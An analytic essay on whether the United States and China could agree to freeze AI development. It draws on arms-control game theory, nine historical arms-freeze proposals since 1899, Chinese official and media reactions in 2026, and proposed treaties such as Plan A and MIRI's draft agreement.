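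Powell also argues that, even without a shift in power, a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once. If monitoring a freeze and standing ready to respond cost a country 5 units a year, and racing cost 40 in total, the freeze would become more expensive after eight years. A permanent freeze would therefore need cheap monitoring or a continuing benefit large enough to cover the expense.

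### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspectors could show each country that the other was keeping its promises, but they might also learn things that would help their own country in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Without the allowance they make for delay, an agreement can deter secret arming if

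[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λB − c

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, which would reveal the work, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects work that has not succeeded. B is how much better off the cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and c is the cost of the work. S is the total value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or conflict, and it limits the reward for compliance.

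With λ at 10%, B at 100, c at 2 and S at 20, the chance of detection must be at least a third. If American intelligence agencies had only a 20% chance of detecting a secret Chinese project, they would need China's help, perhaps through inspections.

The second requirement is that inspections not reveal too much. Suppose visits to Chinese data centres raised the chance of detecting a violation to 50% but also showed Washington how to sabotage the sites. If that knowledge were worth more to Washington than the agreement, Washington would have a reason to break the agreement and use what it had learned. Beijing would expect this and refuse the inspections. No agreement is possible if the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, between the world wars and during the Cold War, when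 most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

For AI, the trade-off probably depends on how the freeze is designed. A full freeze needs closer inspection than a training-only freeze, because inspectors must look for forbidden research as well as large training runs. Chinese inspectors might learn American methods from these inspections, so enforcing a full freeze could give away part of the American lead, even though that design protects the lead best. Gan's monitoring game includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not this security risk.

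Vaynman and Volpe (2023) also point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same data centre can run a hospital's software and train a model for hacking. A government might therefore have innocent commercial reasons for refusing access to one, and its rival could not easily tell whether it was hiding something.

### How much danger is enough

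A serious enough danger can outweigh a state's concern for its relative position. Lieshout observes that a state may join an alliance to avoid being destroyed by a common enemy, even if it resents its ally's larger gains. If both governments saw uncontrolled AI as that kind of threat, China might accept an American lead and the United States might accept a smaller lead.

In the payoff example, suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 1,000, so that each percentage point cut from the risk adds 10 to r. If China expects to overtake and cares only about its own gain, it favors the freeze only if the freeze cuts the risk by more than eight percentage points. The cut must exceed ten points if k is 1 and twelve if k is 2.

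Lower risk need not be the only shared gain from cooperating. In Gan's game, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, of which only 0.9 comes from lower risk and the rest from money saved on development. But governments that expect AI to pay for itself may not count lower spending as a benefit.

The two governments could also disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington thinks a freeze would cut the risk by 12 points and Beijing thinks it would cut it by five, so that r is 120 by the American estimate and 50 by the Chinese one. With k at 1, China refuses, because it needs an r of 100. An American payment of 20 would make the freeze attractive to both. If Beijing expected a cut of only one point, it would need a payment of at least 30, but Washington would offer just under 27 at most, so no payment would satisfy both.

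The more worried country may therefore have to compensate the less worried one, which gives each government a reason to appear less worried than it is. More generally, Powell writes that states have private information and incentives to misrepresent it. A larger offer is more likely to succeed, but it leaves less for the state that makes it. If Washington underestimated how much compensation Beijing wanted, the talks could fail even though a freeze would have benefited both.

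Accidents may not bring the two governments' views together. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more willing to limit weapons. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could even strengthen the case for racing, if officials concluded that they needed better AI for defense. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), however, Vaynman's latest book finds that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

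## Arms freezes since 1899 and who proposed them

In at least four of nine arms freezes proposed since 1899, the side that was ahead in the weapons concerned made the offer and the side that was behind turned it down. The nine proposals fit poorly with the common claim that the country falling behind proposes a freeze and the country in front refuses it. If that claim were right, China would be the likelier sponsor of an AI freeze and the United States the likelier obstacle.

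### Russia and the new field guns

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted a conference to stop the growth of armaments. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that this aim was modest, since it would leave existing forces and the balance of power unchanged. Twenty-six states sent delegates to The Hague in May 1899.

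Money was a large part of Russia's motive. The historian Geoffrey Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, explains that Russia was modernising its industry and found arms harder to afford than its main enemies, Germany and Austria-Hungary, did. Austria was also buying new artillery, which Russia hoped not to have to match. The Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, had first suggested a ten-year agreement with Austria alone. 239 Days' *The Collapse of the Long Peace* (2015) adds that Russia was preoccupied with expanding in the Far East. Best thinks the Tsar had mixed motives and had probably been influenced by Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who had argued in a book that new weapons had made war pointless. Russian scholars tend to judge Russia's role more favourably. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, credit Russian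 diplomacy with a special role in creating modern international law.

The new guns mattered because older ones jumped backwards at every shot, and the crew had to aim again. French engineers built a 75 mm gun that absorbed its own recoil, and early versions could fire up to 22 rounds a minute, compared with five to nine for Germany's latest gun. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, describes how France hid the design until Germany had committed itself to the weaker weapon, at a cost of 140 million marks.

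Germany, which led the refusal at The Hague, was behind France, Russia's ally, in field guns. A halt to new artillery would have locked in the French advantage. But Germany was rich enough to catch up, and its delegates told the conference that their country could afford both arms and social spending.

The Russians asked for five years without increases in peacetime armies or military budgets, and for a halt to improvements in rifles. Their proposal exempted troops in the colonies. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that a country's strength depended not only on the number of soldiers but also on railways, fortresses, schooling and length of service, none of which Russia had offered to limit. His objection applies equally to a training-only freeze, which limits only one ingredient of AI.

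None of the delegates wanted inspectors. The Dutch delegate who presented the rifle proposal said it would insult states to presume them capable of breaking their word, and the senior German delegate agreed.

The Spectator thought Austria would benefit more than any other country from fixing armaments at their current level, but it found that Austrian newspapers called the plan impractical. A Berlin report in the Waikato Argus article *The Czar and Peace* claimed that Germany had hurried to enlarge its army because the Tsar had not cut his own planned armaments.

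The conference declared that limits on military budgets were "extremely desirable" but imposed none. It did agree to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which had little military value at the time. By the second conference, in 1907, aircraft were improving, and Best writes that delegates considered disarmament a waste of time.

Germany gained from refusing a freeze. In 1904 it approved a gun that absorbed recoil, and by the end of 1908 it had re-equipped its artillery at a cost of about 300 million marks. The French gun still fired faster, but each German army corps now had 144 field guns to the French 92. France responded by adding more guns. Stevenson argues that French superiority in artillery helped deter a German attack in 1905 and that French vulnerability helped encourage one in 1914.

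### From the naval holiday to the Washington treaty

Britain's offers to Germany before the First World War contradict the claim. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new battleships. By his count, Germany would give up three ships and Britain five. Britain would have stayed ahead, but its lead would have been two ships smaller than if both had kept building.

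Kaiser Wilhelm II answered that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913 and was also unsuccessful. German leaders suspected him of trying to save money while Britain kept control of the sea. A pause would also have left German shipyards idle and disrupted a building schedule fixed in law. Britain still had the larger fleet when war began in 1914.

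After the First World War, the United States was building enough battleships to overtake Britain, and Japan had an expensive programme of its own. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many they already had. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, finished and unfinished, totalling about 846,000 tons, which was more than he asked of any other country.

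The treaty of February 1922 set these limits on total tonnage.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70%, which it considered the minimum needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. By accepting 60%, Japan got 52,500 tons less than its experts considered safe. In return, it kept the *Mutsu*, a nearly new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without stronger bases there, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so the promise made up for some of the missing tonnage. American codebreakers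 also knew from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so Hughes could safely hold out for that ratio.

Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the government's budget. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, reasoned that Japan could never outbuild the United States, and that an open race would leave it with much less than 60%. Hughes also faced a Congress reluctant to pay for all the ships the US Navy had ordered. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's because it expected to do worse without a treaty. This is the clearest historical case of a trailing country agreeing to a freeze for that reason.

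The treaty provided for no inspectors. But a battleship took about three years to build in a large open shipyard, so other governments had a good chance of noticing a forbidden one long before it was ready.

Competition moved to ships that the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. It also allowed the parties to turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when carriers were overtaking battleships in importance.

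Japanese officers who had opposed the 60% limit gained influence during the 1930s. The United States had also been slow to build the ships it was allowed, so an open race looked less hopeless for Japan than it had in 1921. According to Finke, a party could leave without giving a reason, with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Finke considers the treaty relatively successful, although several parties violated it in spirit or outright.

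By late 1941 Japan's fleet had reached about 70% of American tonnage, the share its admirals had always wanted. But Congress had approved an enormous naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected the ratio to drop to about 30% by 1944. Japan went to war while the balance was still favourable, as Powell's theory predicts a country facing rapid decline may do.

### An American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

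In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would have the right to inspect, and no country would be able to veto punishments. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working.

Moscow would not accept the order of these steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project first, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Even after the United States destroyed them, its scientists would still have known how to build more. Moscow proposed that the United States destroy its weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

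Washington withdrew the plan in 1955. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history of its work under President Lyndon Johnson (2025) explains that it was no longer possible to verify that all existing weapons had been eliminated. American negotiators instead tried to stop the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that make nuclear weapons explode. A production halt could limit stockpiles even if nobody knew exactly how large they were.

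### Johnson's freeze in 1964

In January 1964 Johnson suggested that both superpowers explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning the missiles and planes for carrying out or defending against a long-range attack. By common estimates, the United States had about 830 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 200. American officers knew how far ahead they were. *Memorandum from the Secretaries to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, April 24* (Blouin and Ingelido, 1962) passed on a summary of a 1961 study that projected American superiority through 1963.

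The arms control agency first wanted to offer a 30% cut in nuclear delivery vehicles, with no cut in conventional forces. It could not get approval, and the freeze proposal came out of the same discussions.

American officials designed the freeze to spare the multilateral force, a jointly run NATO nuclear force they were planning. They expected negotiations to take three or four years, by which time the force might already exist. Soviet negotiators attacked the freeze for allowing the force and asked why tactical missiles, which have a shorter range, were exempt.

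The two sides also disagreed about verification. In August 1964 the Americans presented their terms. They did not ask to count existing weapons, but they wanted inspections on Soviet territory. They left the number of inspections open, partly because their own departments disagreed about how much intelligence agencies could detect without them. The Soviet side called the terms excessive. Its ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that an agreement might be possible if the United States dropped inspections, but he made no counter-offer. In a related exchange about nuclear plants, the Soviet ambassador in Washington summed up his country's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

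According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the more basic reason for the refusal was that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. That is an American judgement of Soviet motives, but it fits Moscow's other decisions that year. The Soviet Union also rejected an end to the production of bomb material, saying that it might reveal how much material each side had and endanger Soviet security. Soviet stocks were much smaller than American ones, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, warned that the gap would shrink after 1965 and that a halt might then stop being useful to the United States.

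The United States also rejected proposals whose terms favoured the other side. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that each country keep a small "nuclear umbrella" during disarmament, perhaps fewer than 100 delivery vehicles. The United States refused, in part because such a low, equal ceiling would have ended its superiority. It also turned down a Polish plan to freeze nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two Germanies. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in that area at the time, so only NATO would have been inspected and restrained, while Soviet forces further east could still have threatened Europe.

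The argument about training caps most resembles a 1965 debate inside the American government. The arms control agency suggested banning underground nuclear tests above a certain size. The Joint Chiefs objected that the Soviet Union was ahead in large weapons and could catch up in small ones if only small tests were legal. A low cap on AI training could likewise leave one country with the best large models while its rival caught up in smaller ones.

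The superpowers managed some restraint without a treaty. In 1964 Johnson announced cuts in American production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the Soviet and British leaders announced reductions too. Nobody inspected the cuts, and American officials doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large reactors.

### Why waiting paid off for Moscow

American experts underestimated what the Soviet Union would do next. In a 1964 intelligence estimate, the CIA did not expect it to try to match the United States in intercontinental delivery vehicles, and in 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to build an equally large force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* recounts that many analysts thought Moscow wanted supremacy in all areas, while the board responsible for the estimates doubted that Moscow could realistically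 hope for a decisive lead.

A freeze at 1964 numbers would have preserved an American lead of about 630 intercontinental missiles. Instead, by 1970 the Soviet Union led by about 250, with roughly 1,300 to America's 1,054. An American government that had believed its own forecasts would have seen little to gain from the freeze it was offering.

The change was partly America's own choice. *The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Washington decided to accept parity and cut its Minuteman missile programme by half. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to preserve superiority and repeatedly disagreed with McNamara, according to the Joint History Office. Later in Johnson's presidency, they argued that if the United States first announced that it would deploy missile defences, the Soviet Union would feel pressure to agree to freeze them.

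The United States and the Soviet Union finally agreed to freeze missile launchers in 1972, as part of the SALT I agreements. For five years neither country could start building new launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the agreements also limited missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based missiles, including those under construction, against 1,054 for the United States, but the United States had more bombers and warheads. It also had no plans to add launchers soon, so it gave up little by agreeing to the freeze. Each country monitored the other by satellite, and neither had to admit inspectors.

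By then the Soviet Union was no longer far behind, and the United States had stopped insisting on inspection visits. Both obstacles disappeared between 1964 and 1972, so comparing those years doesn't show which mattered more. Tsarapkin's hint suggests that inspections were a real obstacle, though he never said what Moscow would accept without them.

SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had learned to fit several on one missile, each with its own target, and its number of long-range warheads rose by about half over the agreement's five years. The Soviet Union soon did the same.

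### Brezhnev's moratorium and the American movement

By 1982 the Soviet Union had deployed about 300 SS-20 missiles, each with three warheads and enough range to hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable land-based missiles, but planned to install 572 American ones from late 1983. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that he was stopping further deployment in the European part of the Soviet Union. The moratorium would last until the two sides reached an agreement or the United States began practical preparations to deploy its own missiles.

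The Soviet Union was ahead in this class of weapon and proposed the freeze shortly before its rival was due to catch up. President Ronald Reagan rejected the proposal. He wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle its missiles in return for a NATO promise not to deploy any.

Meanwhile a large American movement was calling for a much wider freeze. In its 1980 founding document, the researcher Randall Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight states approved freeze measures that November. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in 1983, but the Senate blocked it.

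Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would preserve it. Forsberg's supporters answered that the two countries were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles, which were powerful enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. The United States had more long-range warheads in total, many of them on submarines that were hard to find. A freeze would have preserved both advantages, and each side of the debate stressed the one that suited its case. Participants in the AI debate can be just as selective, since the American lead is much larger in chips than in models.

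The United States began deploying its missiles in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out, returning in 1985. Two years later, both countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 1,850 Soviet and 850 American. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases.

Reagan's supporters often credit this result to his refusal. NATO's deployment probably did help, because Moscow wanted the missiles removed. But the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted to spend less on arms and accepted inspections that his predecessors had resisted. Refusing a freeze was also risky, since tension between the superpowers was severe in 1983 and the years without an agreement could have ended much worse.

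### Pakistan and the stocks a freeze would leave alone

Diplomats have tried since the 1990s to negotiate a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Most versions would leave existing stocks untouched. Pakistan objects that India already has more of this material, so the ban would make India's advantage permanent. It also complains about a 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules, which lets India import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for bombs.

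The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block negotiations since 2009 on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. It has kept producing plutonium in that time. Independent estimates give India and Pakistan about 170 to 180 warheads each, though India has more material for making additional ones.

Pakistan has asked for a treaty that covers existing stocks of fissile material as well as new production. India would then have to give up some of its advantage in return for a limit on Pakistan. An equivalent AI treaty would restrict existing models or chips as well as the training of new models.

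### Who proposed, who refused and what followed

The table treats a country as ahead or behind only in the weapons that the freeze would have covered.

| Proposal | Proposer's position | Response | What happened to the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Conference, 1899 | Russia, behind | Germany led the refusal | Germany caught up with much of the French lead in field guns |
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Britain, ahead | Germany refused | Britain stayed ahead |
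| Washington treaty, 1922 | United States, about to overtake Britain | Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted | Limits lasted until the end of 1936, then Japan built freely |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, sole nuclear power | Soviet Union refused | Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Polish plan, 1964 | Poland, whose alliance had no nuclear weapons in the area | NATO refused | Soviet nuclear weapons entered the area later in the decade |
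| Johnson's freeze, 1964 | United States, far ahead | Soviet Union refused | Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles by 1970 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Both countries, roughly level overall | Both accepted | Competition moved to warheads |
| Brezhnev's moratorium, 1982 | Soviet Union, ahead in Europe | United States refused | Both countries destroyed these missiles after 1987 |
| Ban on new bomb material, since 2009 | Many countries, including some with large stocks | Pakistan, behind India, blocks talks | India and Pakistan have similar numbers of warheads |

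A country's expected position explains more of this table than its current position does. Russia proposed a freeze when it feared falling behind Austria, and Brezhnev proposed one when he faced a NATO deployment that would end his advantage. Most of the countries that refused could improve their position by continuing to arm. Germany could buy better guns, the Soviet Union could build bombs and then missiles, and NATO had its own missiles on order. Japan accepted a freeze in 1921, when it had no such prospect.

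The same rule applies when two countries compare today's AI gap with the one they expect later. Historians may read the rule back into the past. One who sees that the Soviet Union built many missiles after 1964, for example, may conclude that it had always planned to, so statements made before the outcome are better evidence. Kato's reasoning in 1921 and the Joint Chiefs' warning about bomb material both support the rule. The American forecasts of 1964 fit it less well, because Washington offered a freeze without expecting to lose its lead.

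Pressure to cut spending seems to help a freeze proposal only when both sides feel it. In 1899 Russia was short of money and Germany claimed not to be, so the Russian appeal, if anything, made Germany less interested. In 1921 the Japanese government and the American Congress both wanted to spend less. AI in 2026 looks more like 1899 if China believes that a freeze would mainly relieve American companies of debts and data-centre costs.

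Easy verification was not enough to secure a freeze. Germany refused the naval holiday even though it would have been about as easy to verify as the Washington treaty, which covered the same kind of ship. But a demand for intrusive inspection gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, and neither of the two successful freezes included such a demand. Best makes the related point that the major military powers had persuaded themselves they could do without the weapons that countries have banned altogether.

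The effect of ratios and compensation is harder to judge. The Washington treaty had both, and SALT I balanced more Soviet missiles against more American warheads. Churchill's offer would have narrowed the British lead slightly and gave Germany nothing else. An unequal agreement can therefore work for a time if the weaker country receives something it values. But no refused proposal in the table offered as much compensation as the Washington treaty's promise about Pacific bases, and a rejected offer that did would better test whether compensation makes the difference.

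### How far ships and missiles resemble AI

Nine cases with two acceptances are too few to show which of five possible explanations is right. The cases are not independent, because Washington or Moscow took part in most of them, so a Soviet habit of refusing inspection could look like a general rule. Historians also remember dramatic public offers better than quiet ones that officials dropped before anyone replied. The count depends, too, on what qualifies as a freeze. Including the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water would add a third acceptance, and that treaty needed no inspectors.

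Deciding which country led also takes judgement. In 1899 Germany was ahead of Russia but behind France. Its refusal at The Hague supports the original claim about leaders if we judge by overall military and industrial strength, but not if we judge by the new field gun.

The physical differences between battleships and AI models probably matter more than the size of the sample. A battleship took years to build, so a country that saw one under construction had time to respond. The American lead in AI models is less than a year by most estimates, so a violation that goes undetected for nine months could matter more than one that went undetected for two years in 1922. Large data centres are visible in roughly the way shipyards were, which is the best reason to think limits on training compute could work like limits on ships.

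The models themselves are much harder to count, because engineers can copy a trained model in hours and run it in another building, which was impossible with a battleship. They can also improve a model after a freeze begins by training it further or giving it better tools, just as navies modernised old ships under the Washington treaty.

The problem that ended the Baruch Plan would arise much sooner with AI. American officials gave up hope of accounting for every nuclear weapon after about a decade of bomb-making. Inspectors of an AI freeze would have no hope of accounting for every copy of a leading model from the start, because its weights fit on a few storage drives.

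## China's objection and treaty terms meant to answer it

Germany in 1912 and the Soviet Union in 1964 suspected that a freeze was the other side's way of staying ahead. Within a day of Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times made the same charge against American calls to slow AI. Chinese officials said less and did not rule out an agreement. Some proposed treaties would answer the charge by letting China catch up, which would make it harder to win support for them in Washington.

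### What officials said

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese wording for "fear-mongering", in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is closer to "spreading threat narratives". Guo could have meant warnings about AI or about China, since the essay contained both. He did not say whether China would accept a limit on development.

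Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published a long article on AI risks the day before. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* notes that Chen's article does not mention the American calls to slow down. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. He wrote that China opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The remedies the newspaper lists include better monitoring, new laws and more research on chips, but not a slowdown.

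Dima (2026) reports in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* that Chen also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to Chinese cybersecurity. A government that fears American models has a reason to want American development to stop, but just as good a reason to build equivalents.

The Commerce Ministry made its remark about American "technological hegemony" on 9 September, in response to the American advisory on distillation. This was three days before Amodei's essay, so the remark was not a reply to him, although *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents it as one. In the same statement, the ministry said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI as an equal, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

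### What state media and experts said

The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its editorials are a good guide to what the party wants readers to hear, but they do not commit the government to anything. On 13 September, an editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports the editorial's argument that Amodei wants to throttle Chinese development first, to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

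The newspaper then quoted experts who agreed. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would slow down (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

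Some people in China favour acting jointly. Zhou Mi, who works at a Commerce Ministry research institute, told the Global Times that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. Even the editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That would limit one route to more capable models, but it is not a general freeze.

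Beijing's own proposals are mostly about access. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good" and called for global rules and standards, according to Bishop's *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (2025). Related headlines in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) show that he raised global governance again in July 2026 and proposed open-source AI to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Sharing models and methods would narrow the American lead, but Xi's proposals, as these sources describe them, would not limit how capable models become.

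### How fair the charge is

The Global Times has a strong case against Amodei's plan. He wants to tighten chip controls alongside the slowdown and coordinate with China last, which could make the locked-in gap much larger. At the earlier rate of about one point of capability per month of lag, a full freeze today would hold the gap near nine points. If chip controls first stretched the American lead to 24 months, the upper end of Anthropic's favourable scenario, the same freeze would hold the gap near 24 points.

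The claims about motive are weaker. Ma's explanation fits September, when many people thought the American lead was shrinking, but not late November, when it seemed to be growing. His prediction that no company would slow down had one exception, OpenAI's pause in late September.

The experts argue more broadly that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to race are both trying to contain China. Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would endanger the American lead. If both choices count as containment, the United States could do nothing to disprove the charge, and Beijing could not use it to decide which agreement to accept.

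A mutual freeze would not need chip controls against China, so its terms could drop them or apply them only to countries outside the agreement. It could still lock in the American lead if it held each country at its current level.

### Plan A would replace the lead with a tie

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, includes a treaty meant to remove the American lead. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says China might agree because its leaders would share American fears about losing control of AI, and because an "enforced tie" would improve the position of a country that is behind.

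The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The group thinks they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They would move the chips into licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, about the plan's principles. The first is to buy time, and the second is "total research transparency", under which frontier laboratories would publish their methods.

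From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models up to a single ceiling, which the two governments would raise for both countries at the same time and rate. Anyone in the world could use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the ceiling when models reached about the level of the most gifted humans, and those models would be used to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. The plan allows about ten years for this work.

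Plan A lets AI development continue because its authors expect a long freeze to fail. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. Cheating would also get easier every year as chips and methods improved.

The American lead in models and methods would probably be gone before the long pause began. If the agreement then broke down, the United States would have little left of its lead except its chips. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The chips would be vulnerable too, because Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada so that each country could destroy the other's computing power if the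 deal failed.

Sharing research could also help cheats. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post asked how a deal could survive the discovery of a method so efficient that either government could run superintelligent AI in secret. Plan A tries to make such a discovery less likely by slowing work on algorithms and getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. A contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. This would stop the American advantage in chips from growing but could leave the existing ratio in place.

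### MIRI's treaty and the lead it gives up

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would stop development much sooner and for longer, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits that the proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". MIRI thinks that lead is short anyway, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

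The measured gap might close only slowly under this treaty, because it sets a very low cap on training and bans research on better methods. Chinese companies could copy some abilities from American models, but they would struggle to build anything as good as the best of them. The United States would mainly give up the use of its lead, including the chance to reach superintelligence first.

Other terms address Chinese complaints more directly. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement, so nobody could say that it excluded China. Export controls would mainly target countries that had not joined. The research ban would exempt AI for specific applications, such as self-driving cars, so it might not cover China's factory robots.

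The treaty has no expiry date and would last until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems. China would therefore not know when it could start catching up again. It might well prefer Plan A, even though MIRI is more open about what the United States would lose.

### Setting the ceiling

Negotiators could also choose an outcome between a permanent gap and an immediate tie. The table starts from Epoch's December 2025 scores, 154 for the best American model and 145 for the best Chinese one. The assumed gain for Chinese models is nine points a year whenever the terms allow, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up.

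| Terms | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country stays where it is | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unequal caps: 154 for the US, 150 for China | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| US stays at 154, China's cap rises 3 points a year | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| One ceiling for both, rising 3 points a year | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One ceiling for both, fixed at 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unequal caps on AI would resemble the Washington treaty's limits on battleships, but they would be harder to write because governments would first have to agree on how to measure capability. Limits on compute would avoid that dispute, but permission to train a larger model would be of little use to a country without the chips to do it.

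A cap that rises only for China spreads the loss of the American lead over several years. If the agreement collapsed after one year, the United States would still be six points ahead, whereas under a single fixed ceiling it could already have lost its whole lead. Washington could also make each increase depend on China's compliance, but Beijing would then have to trust Washington not to invent a violation just before the last increase.

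Sharing models would help China in a different way. Access to American models over the internet would speed up Chinese adoption, but Washington could cut it off. Chen also complains that Chinese users leak sensitive data by putting it into foreign AI products, so Beijing might not want its ministries or armed forces to rely on such access. Copies of the weights would solve both problems. They would also close the gap in models at once, and the United States could never take them back.

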